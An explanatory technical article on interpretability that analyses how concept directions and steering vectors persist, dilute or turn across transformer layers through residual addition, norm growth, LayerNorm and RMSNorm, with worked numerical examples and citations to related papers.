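# Why concept directions persist or drift across transformer layers: residual addition, norm growth, normalization and attention mixing

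## What it means for a concept direction to persist

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers before predicting the next token. In these layers, the numbers come to carry information about the text's meaning, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Many such concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers can measure along this direction to detect the concept, as a linear probe does, or add the direction to the model's numbers to change what the model does, which is called steering.

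A concept direction comes from one layer, but a large model has dozens. Whether it still represents the same concept ten layers later depends on how the layers are connected and on what they learned in training, which researchers can only find out by measuring.

### One layer, step by step

The model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers affect one another. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The state is the vector's value at one position after one layer. Before the first layer, the state is the token's embedding, the vector that the model stores for that token.

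Most current models consist of pre-norm layers, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in equations. Such a layer first makes a normalized copy of the state, which takes out most of the information about how long the vector was. LayerNorm is the older recipe for this, and Llama 2 and other models use a simpler one, RMSNorm. The attention sublayer works from the normalized copies at this position and at all earlier ones. Each of its heads computes a weight for every one of those positions, multiplies the content there by a learned matrix, and sums the results according to the weights. The heads' outputs together make up the attention write, a vector that the layer adds to the state. Then the layer makes a second normalized copy, this time of the updated state. The MLP sublayer, two matrices with a nonlinear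 function between them, turns that copy into another vector without drawing on any other position. This is the MLP write, and the layer adds it too. With $x$ for the old state, $X$ for the states at this and all earlier positions, $m$ for the state halfway through and $x'$ for the new one:

$$m = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(X)), \qquad x' = m + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(m))$$

People in the field say that a layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it. Both words stand for matrix multiplications.

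A pre-norm layer normalizes only the copies of the stream that it reads, and adds its writes to the stream unchanged. The state after any layer is therefore the sum of the embedding and all writes so far. Early transformers instead normalized the output of each block, which rescaled the stream itself. After the last layer, the read-out (a final normalization followed by the unembedding matrix) turns the state into a score for each possible next token.

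Elhage and colleagues concluded from this sum that information added by a layer stays in its subspace unless another layer actively deletes it, which makes persistence the natural expectation. They also saw hints of deletion. Some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they detect a component of the state and add its negative. Some attention heads seem to do something similar. Their framework leaves out layer normalization because, up to a variable scaling, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. That was reasonable for their purposes, but the variable scaling could be one reason a direction matters less at a later layer.

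### Concept vectors and cosine

To get a concept vector, a researcher runs the model on a set of texts that express the concept and on matched texts that do not, averages the states within each set at one layer, and subtracts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, call this the de facto standard for steering vectors. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, defines it formally, with the state at the last token of each text. If $\bar h^{+}_{\ell}$ and $\bar h^{-}_{\ell}$ are the two averages at layer $\ell$, then

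$$v_\ell = \bar h^{+}_{\ell} - \bar h^{-}_{\ell}, \qquad u_\ell = \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

where $v_\ell$ is the concept vector and $u_\ell$, the same vector scaled to length one, is the concept direction.

The subtraction removes what the two sets of texts have in common, but it leaves other differences between them, which can be large. Kocielnik and colleagues built vectors from instructions to take or avoid risk in a card game and a balloon game. When they projected out surface cues, such as those for choosing larger quantities, the vectors kept only 32% of their effect on the model's choices. So part of what looks like a concept moving from layer to layer may be a wording cue. The subtraction also hides how much the individual pairs of texts vary, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares each pair's difference with the average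 difference.

The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The vector (2, 1) has a cosine of 1 with (4, 2), because the two point the same way and length does not count. Its cosine with (1, 2) is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. With (−1, 2) it is 0, a right angle, and with (−2, −1), which points the opposite way, it is −1. In a space of 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between layers therefore means that the direction has changed a lot but is still much closer to the original than a random direction would be. Some authors, Henry among them, report the absolute value of the cosine, which makes a complete reversal look the same as no change.

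### Three different questions

People who ask whether a concept direction persists may mean any of three things.

One sense of persistence is survival, meaning that a vector written by an earlier layer is still in the residual stream and later writes have not cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues' remark about deletion concerns this sense.

Another sense of persistence, the strict one used from here on, is measured by computing the concept direction afresh at a later layer and taking its cosine with the earlier one. Henry is explicit that each layer's direction is an independent estimate from the same texts, so "rotation" means a difference between estimates, not the observed movement of one vector through the network. Over 493 combinations of concept and model, Henry compared the directions at the start and end of the range of layers in which the concept becomes separable, and found a mean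 cosine of 0.285. Estimation noise alone would have left it near 0.97, so the differences are real.

Finally, a direction from an earlier layer can persist in the sense that later layers still respond to it when someone adds it to the stream. Elhage and colleagues express this in terms of weights. They multiply the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one to get "virtual weights", which measure how much the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote.

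A made-up model with only three coordinates is enough to pull the answers apart. Suppose that texts with the concept and texts without it produce these mean states:

| After layer | Mean state with concept | Mean state without | Concept vector | Cosine with layer 10 | Share of (3, 0, 0) in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (3, 0, 10) | (0, 0, 10) | (3, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.29 |
| 11 | (3, 0, 30) | (0, 0, 30) | (3, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.10 |
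| 12 | (3, 4, 30) | (0, 0, 30) | (3, 4, 0) | 0.6 | 0.10 |

(The share is the length of the old vector divided by the length of the state that contains it.)

Layer 11 adds 20 units along the third coordinate whatever the text is about. The vector (3, 0, 0) stays in the stream unchanged but becomes a much smaller share of a longer state, which is called dilution. Dilution doesn't change the concept direction, because a write common to both sets of texts cancels in the subtraction. Layer 12 adds 4 units along the second coordinate only on texts with the concept. The old vector is still there in full, but the concept direction is now 53 degrees from where it was. This change is called turning, and it happens when new writes that depend on the concept point elsewhere. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured a turn of about 29 degrees from one layer to the next in twelve-layer models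 of the GPT-2 type. Drift means any loss of persistence, whatever the cause.

Suppose layer 12 computes its write from the first coordinate, and every later layer depends only on the second. Adding an extra (3, 0, 0) after layer 11 roughly doubles layer 12's write, which affects the rest of the model, but adding it after layer 12 has almost no effect. By then the old vector is still fully intact, but the newly estimated direction only partly agrees with it, and later layers barely respond to the old vector. If layer 12 had written (−3, 4, 0) instead, the old vector would have vanished and the new direction would be at right angles to it, yet the concept would be, if anything, slightly easier to detect than before.

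### Where the answers come apart in real models

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found something close to the made-up case in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. They let the model choose between pairs of tasks, worked out from its choices how much it favoured each task, and trained a linear probe at each of 20 layers to predict that quantity from the state. Each probe's weights form a direction, but because it is fitted rather than a difference of means, its cosines are not strictly comparable with Henry's. From about layer 26 onward, the directions from different layers agree. They then steered the model by adding each layer's own direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. At layer 23, with a vector 6% as long as the typical state, the model chose the task that received the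 addition about 99% of the time, and with the signs swapped it chose that task about 1% of the time. The effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26 and collapsed above layer 35, so the direction persists after the model has largely stopped responding to it.

One plausible reason is that attention has by then carried the preference from the task's tokens to the end of the prompt, where the choice forms, so a late edit to the task's tokens no longer affects it. Consistent with this, Gilg and colleagues swapped states between runs and found that the end-of-turn token matters most for the choice in the middle layers. They also tested a much larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, where a probe predicted preferences slightly better than Gemma's but steered about fifteen times more weakly. That pilot covered only ten task pairs and six layers, and the model routes each token through only some of its weights,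 so the result is weak evidence about large models in general. It is still decent evidence that later layers need not use a direction that a probe can read.

Gilg and colleagues distinguish the cosine between two probes from the agreement of their predictions. They trained probes on different personas of the same model and found an average weight cosine of only 0.09, but each probe still predicted the other personas' preferences to some extent.

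Persistence matters in practice because researchers routinely take a direction from one layer and use it at another. They usually pick the layer where the two sets of texts separate best, but Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, objects that this captures only one moment of an ongoing process. Reusing a direction across layers does sometimes work well. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes for numerical values, trained at one layer, kept their accuracy at the other layers of several models with only minor shifts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), vectors for behaviours such as refusal or sycophancy were most similar at neighbouring layers. A vector from layer 13 also steered the model when added at other layers, and did so more strongly at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer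 17. The paper's explanation is that the model has already used the information by then. Growth in the residual stream's norm may contribute, since it weakens the relative effect of a vector of fixed size, although gradual growth does not obviously produce a steep drop.

Four features of the architecture may cause drift and fading response. Residual addition keeps old content in the stream, but every write that differs between texts with the concept and texts without it changes the concept vector. The added writes also lengthen the state from layer to layer, and this norm growth makes a vector of fixed length a shrinking part of the whole. Whether a given write dilutes the old concept vector or turns the concept direction depends on how much of that write differs between the two sets of texts. Normalization gives each sublayer a rescaled copy of the state, so a vector's effect depends on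 its size relative to the rest of the state. Attention mixing brings in content from other positions after a learned matrix has transformed it, so information about the concept can arrive pointing in a new direction.

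## What addition predicts, and how a growing norm dilutes old content

Residual addition is the easiest of these features to work out on paper, because it fixes exactly how the concept vector at one layer relates to the concept vector at the next. Write $h_\ell$ for the state at one position after layer $\ell$, $h_0$ for the embedding, and $w_\ell$ for the sum of layer $\ell$'s attention write and MLP write. The sum on which Elhage and colleagues build their framework is then

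$$h_L = h_0 + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_L$$

Ferrando and colleagues extend this sum to the output. Leaving aside the final normalization, a token's score is the sum of contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP. Early content therefore has a direct route to the prediction, as well as indirect routes through later layers.

### A recurrence for the concept vector

Both mean states behind a concept vector are sums over the same layers, so their difference builds up one layer at a time:

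$$v_\ell = v_{\ell-1} + d_\ell, \qquad d_\ell = \bar w^{+}_\ell - \bar w^{-}_\ell$$

where $\bar w^{+}_\ell$ is layer $\ell$'s mean write on texts that express the concept and $\bar w^{-}_\ell$ is its mean write on the matched texts that do not. This is exact for any pair of text sets. It doesn't assume that the layers are linear, or that the concept really corresponds to a single direction.

A write common to both sets, like layer 11's in the three-coordinate model, cancels out of $d_\ell$ however long it is, so it dilutes the concept without turning its direction. Only the concept-dependent write $d_\ell$ can turn the concept direction, and its size matters relative to the concept vector, which may be much shorter than the state. If the concept vector is a twentieth as long as the state, a concept-dependent write as long as the concept vector and at right angles to it turns the direction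 by 45 degrees but barely moves the state.

To get a formula, split $d_\ell$ into a part along the old concept vector and a part across it, and measure both as multiples of the old vector's length:

$$d_\ell = a\,v_{\ell-1} + b\,\lVert v_{\ell-1}\rVert\,n$$

Here $n$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $v_{\ell-1}$. The new concept vector extends $1+a$ lengths along the old one and $b$ lengths across it, so by Pythagoras

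$$\cos(v_{\ell-1}, v_\ell) = \frac{1+a}{\sqrt{(1+a)^2 + b^2}}$$

In the three-coordinate model above, layer 12 had $a=0$ and $b=4/3$, which gives a cosine of 0.6, as before. A positive $a$ strengthens the old vector, so the same $b$ turns its direction less, while a negative $a$ weakens the vector and lets $b$ turn it more. With $b=0.3$, the cosine is 0.98 if $a=0.5$ and 0.86 if $a=-0.5$. At $a=-1$ the layer has erased the old vector and the cosine is zero, and below that the old component changes sign.

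Small turns can add up to a lot over a deep model. Suppose that $a=0$ at every layer and that each concept-dependent write is perpendicular to all the earlier ones and to the starting vector. This is roughly what one would expect if each layer's write had nothing to do with the others, because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular. The component along the starting vector then never changes, while the concept vector gets longer by a factor of $\sqrt{1+b^2}$ per layer. After $n$ layers the cosine with the start is $(1+b^2)^{-n/2}$:

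| $b$ | Turn per layer | Cosine between neighbouring layers | Cosine with the start after 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9° | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.995 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 11.3° | 0.981 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 16.7° | 0.958 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 0.894 | 0.04 |

So a cosine as low as the 0.285 that Henry measured can arise without a drastic change at any single layer. Even when the cosine between neighbouring layers is 0.96, the stream can lose most of its alignment with the original direction over thirty layers. In every row, the original vector is still in the stream at full length, and the cosine is low only because of what later layers have added to the stream.

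The cosines between neighbouring layers don't determine the cosine between distant layers, because successive writes need not go in new directions. With $b=0.1$, thirty writes that always turn the concept vector the same way in a single plane rotate it by 171 degrees, nearly reversing it. If the writes turn it back and forth instead, it ends up about where it started. In both cases the neighbouring cosine is 0.995, the same as when every write goes in a new direction.

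### Dilution

The cosine formula for the concept vector doesn't contain the length of the state. To see what norm growth does, compare whole states. Let $W$ be the sum of all writes between layer $\ell$ and layer $L$, so that $h_L = h_\ell + W$. If those writes are all perpendicular to $h_\ell$, the dot product of the two states is just $\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2$, and

$$\cos(h_\ell, h_L) = \frac{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_L\rVert} = \frac{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_L\rVert}$$

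If the writes after layer $\ell$ are orthogonal to $h_\ell$, the cosine between $h_\ell$ and $h_L$ equals $\lVert h_\ell\rVert / \lVert h_L\rVert$. The cosine is higher than this ratio if the writes partly point along $h_\ell$, and lower if they partly cancel it. The dilution of a single old vector doesn't depend on the angle between the writes and $h_\ell$. As long as nothing cancels the vector, its length stays the same, and its share of the state's norm is multiplied by exactly $\lVert h_\ell\rVert / \lVert h_L\rVert$.

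How fast old content is diluted depends on the length of later writes. Suppose the writes are independent, roughly perpendicular and equally long, and the embedding is negligible. Squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add, so the norm grows like the square root of depth, and the cosine between the states at layers $\ell$ and $L$ is about $\sqrt{\ell/L}$. That is 0.5 between layers 12 and 48, and 0.91 between layers 40 and 48. Under these assumptions, dilution is faster in early layers than in later ones.

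Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL grows by a roughly constant factor of about 1.045 per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers the state becomes 4.9 times as long, so a vector that is 10% as long as the state at layer 5 is only 2% as long at layer 41. Old content loses half its share every 16 layers, regardless of the layer where it was written. If every write were perpendicular to the state, the cosine between the states at layers 5 and 41 would be about 0.2. The actual cosine is probably higher, because Heimersheim and Turner also found that writes unrelated to the state would produce far less growth than they observed, so at least some of each write must point along the state.

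Heimersheim and Turner prove that the lengths of a layer's attention and MLP writes must add up to at least the growth rate minus one, as a fraction of the state's length. For a rate of 1.045, the minimum is 4.5%, which is enough only if both writes point exactly along the state. A write perpendicular to the state has to be 30% as long as the state to produce the same growth.

One possible reason that training produces longer and longer writes is that old content gets in the way. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the coordinates by 100 to 1. With so many neurons sharing the stream, removing content that later layers no longer use may help.

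A layer could cancel an old vector directly by writing its negative. But a pre-norm layer computes its write from a normalized copy of the state, in which the old vector is divided by the state's length. Suppose a layer with fixed weights detects the old vector and subtracts it in proportion, and that the subtraction is exact when the state has length 100. On a token where the state has length 80, the layer subtracts 1.25 times the vector and leaves a quarter of it pointing backwards. At length 125, it subtracts only 0.8 of the vector. Heimersheim and Turner think that a model could cancel old content approximately if it could predict the scale, but that accurate cancellation is hard. They favour the explanation that overshadowing old content is easier. If new content is 4.5% larger at each layer, it overshadows what came before, and the model doesn't need to know the exact size of the old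 content.

When one layer swamps old content by lengthening the state, the next layer has to write a longer vector to have the same influence, because a write of the same absolute length now makes up a smaller share of the state. Writes of constant absolute length give the square-root growth above, and writes whose length is a constant fraction of the state's length give exponential growth.

### Where growth and turning meet

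Dilution and turning are connected in a growing stream, though they come from different kinds of write. If a concept vector stays the same length, its share of the state shrinks at the growth rate, even though its direction persists. To keep its share when the state's norm grows by a factor of 1.045 per layer, the vector must get 4.5% longer per layer. This requires $(1+a)^2 + b^2 = 1.045^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the parts of the write parallel and perpendicular to the vector, as fractions of its length. Any lengthening that comes from $b$ also turns the vector.

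Many combinations of $a$ and $b$ satisfy this. With $a=0.045$ and $b=0$, each layer amplifies the existing vector and the concept direction doesn't change. With $a=0$ and $b=0.30$, each layer keeps the concept strong by adding new evidence for it in a new direction, and after thirty layers the cosine with the starting direction is down to 0.27, as in the fourth row of the table. The two models would have concept vectors of the same length at every layer. Which one a real model resembles more depends on whether its later layers copy a concept or recompute it, and that has to be measured.

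The larger weights that make the norm grow can also turn a concept direction faster, if they lengthen the concept-dependent part of what each layer adds. Norm growth alone cannot turn the direction. If a concept vector has length 1 and each of thirty layers adds a concept-dependent vector of length 0.1, perpendicular to the original concept vector and to all earlier additions, the cosine between the original and final concept vectors is 0.88. If the added vectors start at length 0.1 and grow by 4.5% per layer, the cosine is 0.64.

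### Does addition guarantee anything?

The recurrence holds for every model with residual addition, including one whose layers rotate every concept as fast as possible, so it does not by itself show that concept directions persist. People in the field still often cite the additive structure as a reason to expect that directions carry over and that steering vectors work. John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, rejects that inference in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*.

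Elhage and colleagues called the stream's structure deeply linear, and Hewitt specifies that it is linear in the writes, each of which enters the sum with weight one. But if someone adds a vector $v$ to the state after layer $q$, layer $q+1$ receives a different input and computes a different write, and so does every layer after it. The state at a later layer is therefore not the original state plus $v$, or plus some simple function of $v$. Hewitt attributes this mainly to the nonlinearity in the MLP and the normalization, and to a lesser degree to attention, which brings in content from other positions.

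He considers a network without skip connections, which carry the old state around a layer and add it to the layer's output. In such a network, each layer's output replaces the state. The state is still a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with weight one on the latest and zero on the rest. Linearity in the writes is therefore not enough to make directions persist, since they need not persist in this network.

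He is right that neither persistence nor steering is guaranteed. But the two networks differ in the weights he compares. Without skip connections, the recurrence loses its first term and becomes $v_\ell = d_\ell$. A concept direction then persists only if the layer actively reproduces it, and a layer with random weights would map it to an unrelated direction. With skip connections, a layer that does nothing relevant to the concept leaves the concept vector unchanged, and a layer with random weights adds something short and roughly perpendicular. Concept directions therefore persist by default, and the model has to learn to change them.

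Murphy and Brostow (2026) check this default in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* using the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change to the state at one layer changes the state at the end. One layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix, from the skip connection, plus a matrix for the layer's own response. They took ten language models, kept the trained embedding and read-out, and reset all the layers in between to random weights. The Jacobian of the whole stack was then close to the identity, so small vectors passed through almost unchanged.

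The trained layers did much more than pass vectors along. For each word, Murphy and Brostow found the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, then compared how different models arrange these directions relative to one another. On a similarity score where 0 means unrelated arrangements and 1 means matching ones, late layers of models from different families scored 0.78. With the layers reset to random weights, the score was still 0.57, because the trained read-outs resemble one another and the skip connections carry them back through the layers. The other 0.21 came from training the layers. Passing vectors along is therefore a real default, but it describes a model before its layers have learned anything. Modest departures from it could also compound. If each of thirty layers can amplify a vector by up to 10%, the whole stack can amplify it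 by up to a factor of 17.

Hewitt concedes that residual connections very likely make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow of information, and that this may be why adding vectors works as well as it does. But he argues that each method still has to be shown to work, because the architecture doesn't imply that it will.

One part of Hewitt's argument is weaker for current models. He denies that a layer's write is linear in any useful sense, partly because he puts a normalization on the MLP's output. Pre-norm layers don't normalize that output, so an MLP's write is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each weighted by how active the neuron is. The activities still depend nonlinearly on the state, which is enough for his main objection. Attention heads and MLPs differ in what they read. A head often works in a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions, so a vector outside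 the subspaces it reads affects it only through the normalization. Hewitt notes that the corresponding statement is vacuous for an MLP whose weight matrix has full rank, since nothing lies outside the space it reads.

### Why the layers share one basis

Taking the cosine between directions from two layers assumes that the coordinates mean the same thing at both layers. In a network without skip connections, they need not. One could rotate the state after layer 10 by any rotation $R$ and undo the rotation in the input weights of layer 11 without changing the function the network computes. The cosine between a concept direction at layer 10 and one at layer 11 would then depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

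A transformer does allow one such rotation. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating every matrix that interacts with the residual stream leaves the model's behaviour the same. This also holds with RMSNorm, because a rotation preserves lengths. But *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers for large models, derives that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share a single rotation $R$ for the computation to stay exact. This rotates the concept directions of all layers together, so the cosines between layers don't change.

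If the state is rotated by $R$ after layer 10 but not after layer 11, the skip connection delivers $Rh$ instead of the old state $h$. To reach the correct sum $h + w$, layer 11 then has to write $w + (I-R)h$. The extra term $(I-R)h$ is 17% as long as the state if $R$ turns the state by 10 degrees, and about 1.4 times as long if $R$ is a random rotation in a high-dimensional space. The layer would also have to produce this term exactly, at every position, from a normalized copy of the state. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) shows that no nonlinear layer can absorb the term, so the only change of basis that remains free is one shared by the whole network.

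They add that a skip connection alone doesn't tie the layers together. If layer $\ell$ just multiplies the state by a matrix $W_\ell$ and adds the result, the whole step is multiplication by $I + W_\ell$, and one can choose a new $W_\ell$ to absorb any change of basis on either side. Tying the layers together also requires a nonlinearity. Transformers have both, since even the attention sublayer normalizes its input.

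Murphy and Brostow (November 2026) use the same coupling to narrow down which shared changes of basis are possible. If a matrix $M$ stretches the stream more in some directions than in others, RMSNorm divides each stretched state by its new length. This correction differs from state to state, so no fixed matrix in the next layer can undo it. They prove that only rotations combined with uniform scaling are possible, and the small constant that RMSNorm uses to avoid division by zero rules out the scaling. LayerNorm also permits a shift along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, but this doesn't affect the word directions they study. Because skip connections put every layer in the same basis, a single normalized read anywhere in the network restricts all of them. The angles between directions within one model are therefore a property of the function it computes.

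Two models trained separately can still differ by a global rotation. Murphy and Brostow fitted such a rotation on a sample of words, and it mapped the directions of other words from one language model to another 92% as successfully as the best unrestricted linear map. They don't attribute this to normalization, because it constrains each model separately and so can't explain why two models should differ only by a rotation.

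A model can still learn to turn a concept direction through concept-dependent writes. The argument only says that layers can't drift into different coordinates without affecting the loss. Jeong and colleagues tested this on small 16-layer networks that classify handwritten digits, measuring the cosine between the leading input directions of neighbouring weight matrices. With skip connections and a standard nonlinearity (ReLU, which sets negative values to zero), the cosine reached 0.96 after training. Without the nonlinearity, it was 0.26. In a separate run that started from very small weights, the purely linear network aligned its layers to 0.99 after one pass through the data, then lost the alignment as each layer rotated 83 to 90 degrees. When the researchers removed the component of each weight update that doesn't affect the loss, the alignment collapsed only after they stopped removing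 it. Inserting rotations into trained networks did not harm the linear one but broke the one with ReLU.

The layers were more closely aligned when the nonlinearity was further from linear. With an almost linear one, which multiplies negative values by 0.9, rotating the layers separately is no longer entirely without effect, yet the cosine was only 0.27. It was 0.53 with a factor of 0.5 and 0.91 with a factor of 0.1. These cosines compare weight matrices in toy networks without attention, and the drift experiments used a single random seed. Jeong and colleagues found similar alignment in most of the trained weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, but have not checked whether layers drift in this way while a model of that size is training.

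## What LayerNorm and RMSNorm do to a direction

Each sublayer of a pre-norm transformer computes its output from a normalized copy of the residual stream, so a concept's direction in the copy can differ somewhat from its direction in the stream. The size of the difference depends mostly on the length of each token's state vector and on how much of the concept vector lies along the state.

### The two formulas

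Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, write LayerNorm as

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the state's coordinates and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors, the same for every token, and $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper formula without the mean or the bias:

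$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of coordinates. They suspected that subtracting the mean contributes little to LayerNorm's success, and their translation models did about as well without it.

For the state (5, 3, 1, 3), LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 3, to get (2, 0, −2, 0), then divides by the standard deviation to get (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). RMSNorm divides the original state by its root mean square, 3.32, to get (1.51, 0.90, 0.30, 0.90). Both results have length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates, and doubling the original state would not change them. The division is done separately for each token and removes all information about the length of that token's state.

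LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which removes the state's component along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes LayerNorm as a projection onto the hyperplane perpendicular to that vector, followed by scaling to length $\sqrt{D}$.

The gain stretches some coordinates more than others. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that RMSNorm's output always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on $\gamma$. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, finds that LayerNorm's outputs lie inside an ellipsoid with one dimension fewer, usually close to its surface. Unequal gains change directions. For example, a gain of (1.5, 1) turns the vector (1, 1) by 11 degrees. The sublayer's input weights can absorb the gain, since it is the same linear map for every token, but no fixed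 matrix can absorb the division, because the divisor changes from token to token.

In a pre-norm layer, normalization acts on a copy of the residual stream, so it can change the stream's concept direction only by changing what a sublayer adds to the stream.

### Directions that LayerNorm always erases

In a pre-norm model with LayerNorm, adding any multiple of the all-ones vector to a state changes neither the sublayers' inputs nor the model's output, because every LayerNorm, including the final one, removes it. Any part of a concept vector along the all-ones vector would therefore persist through every layer without affecting the model's computation. It would still affect cosines between raw states, and a probe trained on raw states could use it.

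Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, derive the corresponding direction on the output side. Subtracting the bias from LayerNorm's output and dividing each coordinate by its gain gives a vector whose coordinates sum to zero. If no gain is zero, the output therefore never varies along the direction with coordinates $1/\gamma_i$, and an input weight vector pointing that way would produce the same number for every token. They also prove that RMSNorm has no such direction, because it contains no fixed projection.

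They checked both predictions on 14 architectures with random weights. The predicted direction appeared to four decimal places in all nine LayerNorm models and in none of the five RMSNorm models. Gains normally start at one, so the predicted direction in an untrained model is the all-ones vector, and the check adds little beyond the algebra.

Losing the all-ones direction, one of hundreds or thousands, rarely matters, and does so only if training has put a concept there. In 768 dimensions, a random unit vector has a component of about 0.036 along that direction, so LayerNorm removes roughly a thousandth of the vector's squared length.

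### What a sublayer receives of a small change

The division has a larger effect, and the Jacobian describes it for small changes. Leave out the gain, write $\hat x = x/\lVert x\rVert$ for the direction of the state, and add a small vector $\delta$. Moving sideways barely changes a vector's length, so to first order the new length is $\lVert x\rVert + \hat x\cdot\delta$. Dividing by it gives

$$\sqrt D\,\frac{x+\delta}{\lVert x+\delta\rVert} \approx \sqrt D\,\frac{x+\delta}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(1-\frac{\hat x\cdot\delta}{\lVert x\rVert}\right) \approx \sqrt D\,\hat x + \frac{\sqrt D}{\lVert x\rVert}\bigl(\delta - (\hat x\cdot\delta)\,\hat x\bigr)$$

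where the last step drops terms that contain $\delta$ twice. The Jacobian is therefore

$$J = \frac{\sqrt D}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I - \hat x\hat x^{\top}\right)$$

and a gain multiplies it from the left. Lei (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block*, proves the same formula. For LayerNorm, Xiong and colleagues derive the same form with the mean-subtracted state in place of $x$, plus a second projection that removes the all-ones component.

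Because of the scale factor $\sqrt D/\lVert x\rVert$, a vector of fixed length moves the normalized copy half as much when the state is twice as long, which is dilution in the sublayer's input. The projection $I - \hat x\hat x^{\top}$ removes the radial part of $\delta$, the part along the current state, because lengthening a state doesn't change its normalized copy.

Suppose a concept direction has a cosine of $c$ with the state and someone adds a small vector along it. The projection shortens the vector to $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its length and rotates it away from the concept direction by an angle whose cosine is also $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. With $c=0.1$, the vector loses 0.5% of its length and rotates by 6 degrees. With $c=0.5$, it loses 13% and rotates by 30 degrees. Because the projection depends on the token's state, one concept direction reaches the sublayer as slightly different directions on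 different tokens. The projection also weakens repeated additions, since each one makes the state overlap more with the concept.

The radial part stays in the stream and affects later layers. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, point out that the skip connection carries forward exactly the component that the projection removed from the sublayer's input. Suppose the state is (10, 0) and the next sublayer writes (0, 5). If we first double the state to (20, 0), the sublayer receives the same normalized input and still writes (0, 5). But the new state is (20, 5) instead of (10, 5), which is 14 degrees from the first axis instead of 27, so the following sublayer receives a different input. Radial growth therefore doesn't change the next write, but makes it smaller relative to the state.

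### When the added vector is large

Steering vectors are often too long for a first-order formula to be accurate. Lei shows that if the added vector is at most a fraction $\eta$ of the state's length, the formula is off by at most $3\eta^2/(1-\eta)^2$ of the normalized copy's length. This bound is 0.8% for $\eta=0.05$, 3.7% for $\eta=0.1$ and 300% for $\eta=0.5$. The last is too loose to be useful, though Lei notes that the factor 3 is larger than it needs to be.

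A vector at right angles to the state allows an exact calculation. If its length is $r$ times the state's, the normalized copy has a component $r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ along the vector and $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ along the old state, both as fractions of the copy's length:

| Vector's length relative to the state | First-order prediction along the vector | Actual component along the vector | Component left along the old state |
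|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.958 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.949 | 0.316 |

When the added vector is 6% as long as the state, the strength Gilg and colleagues used to steer Gemma's preferences, the first-order formula is almost exact for a single normalization. At three times the state's length, steering has almost saturated. The normalized copy that the sublayer reads keeps less than a third of its original component along the old state, so everything else about the token is much weaker in it.

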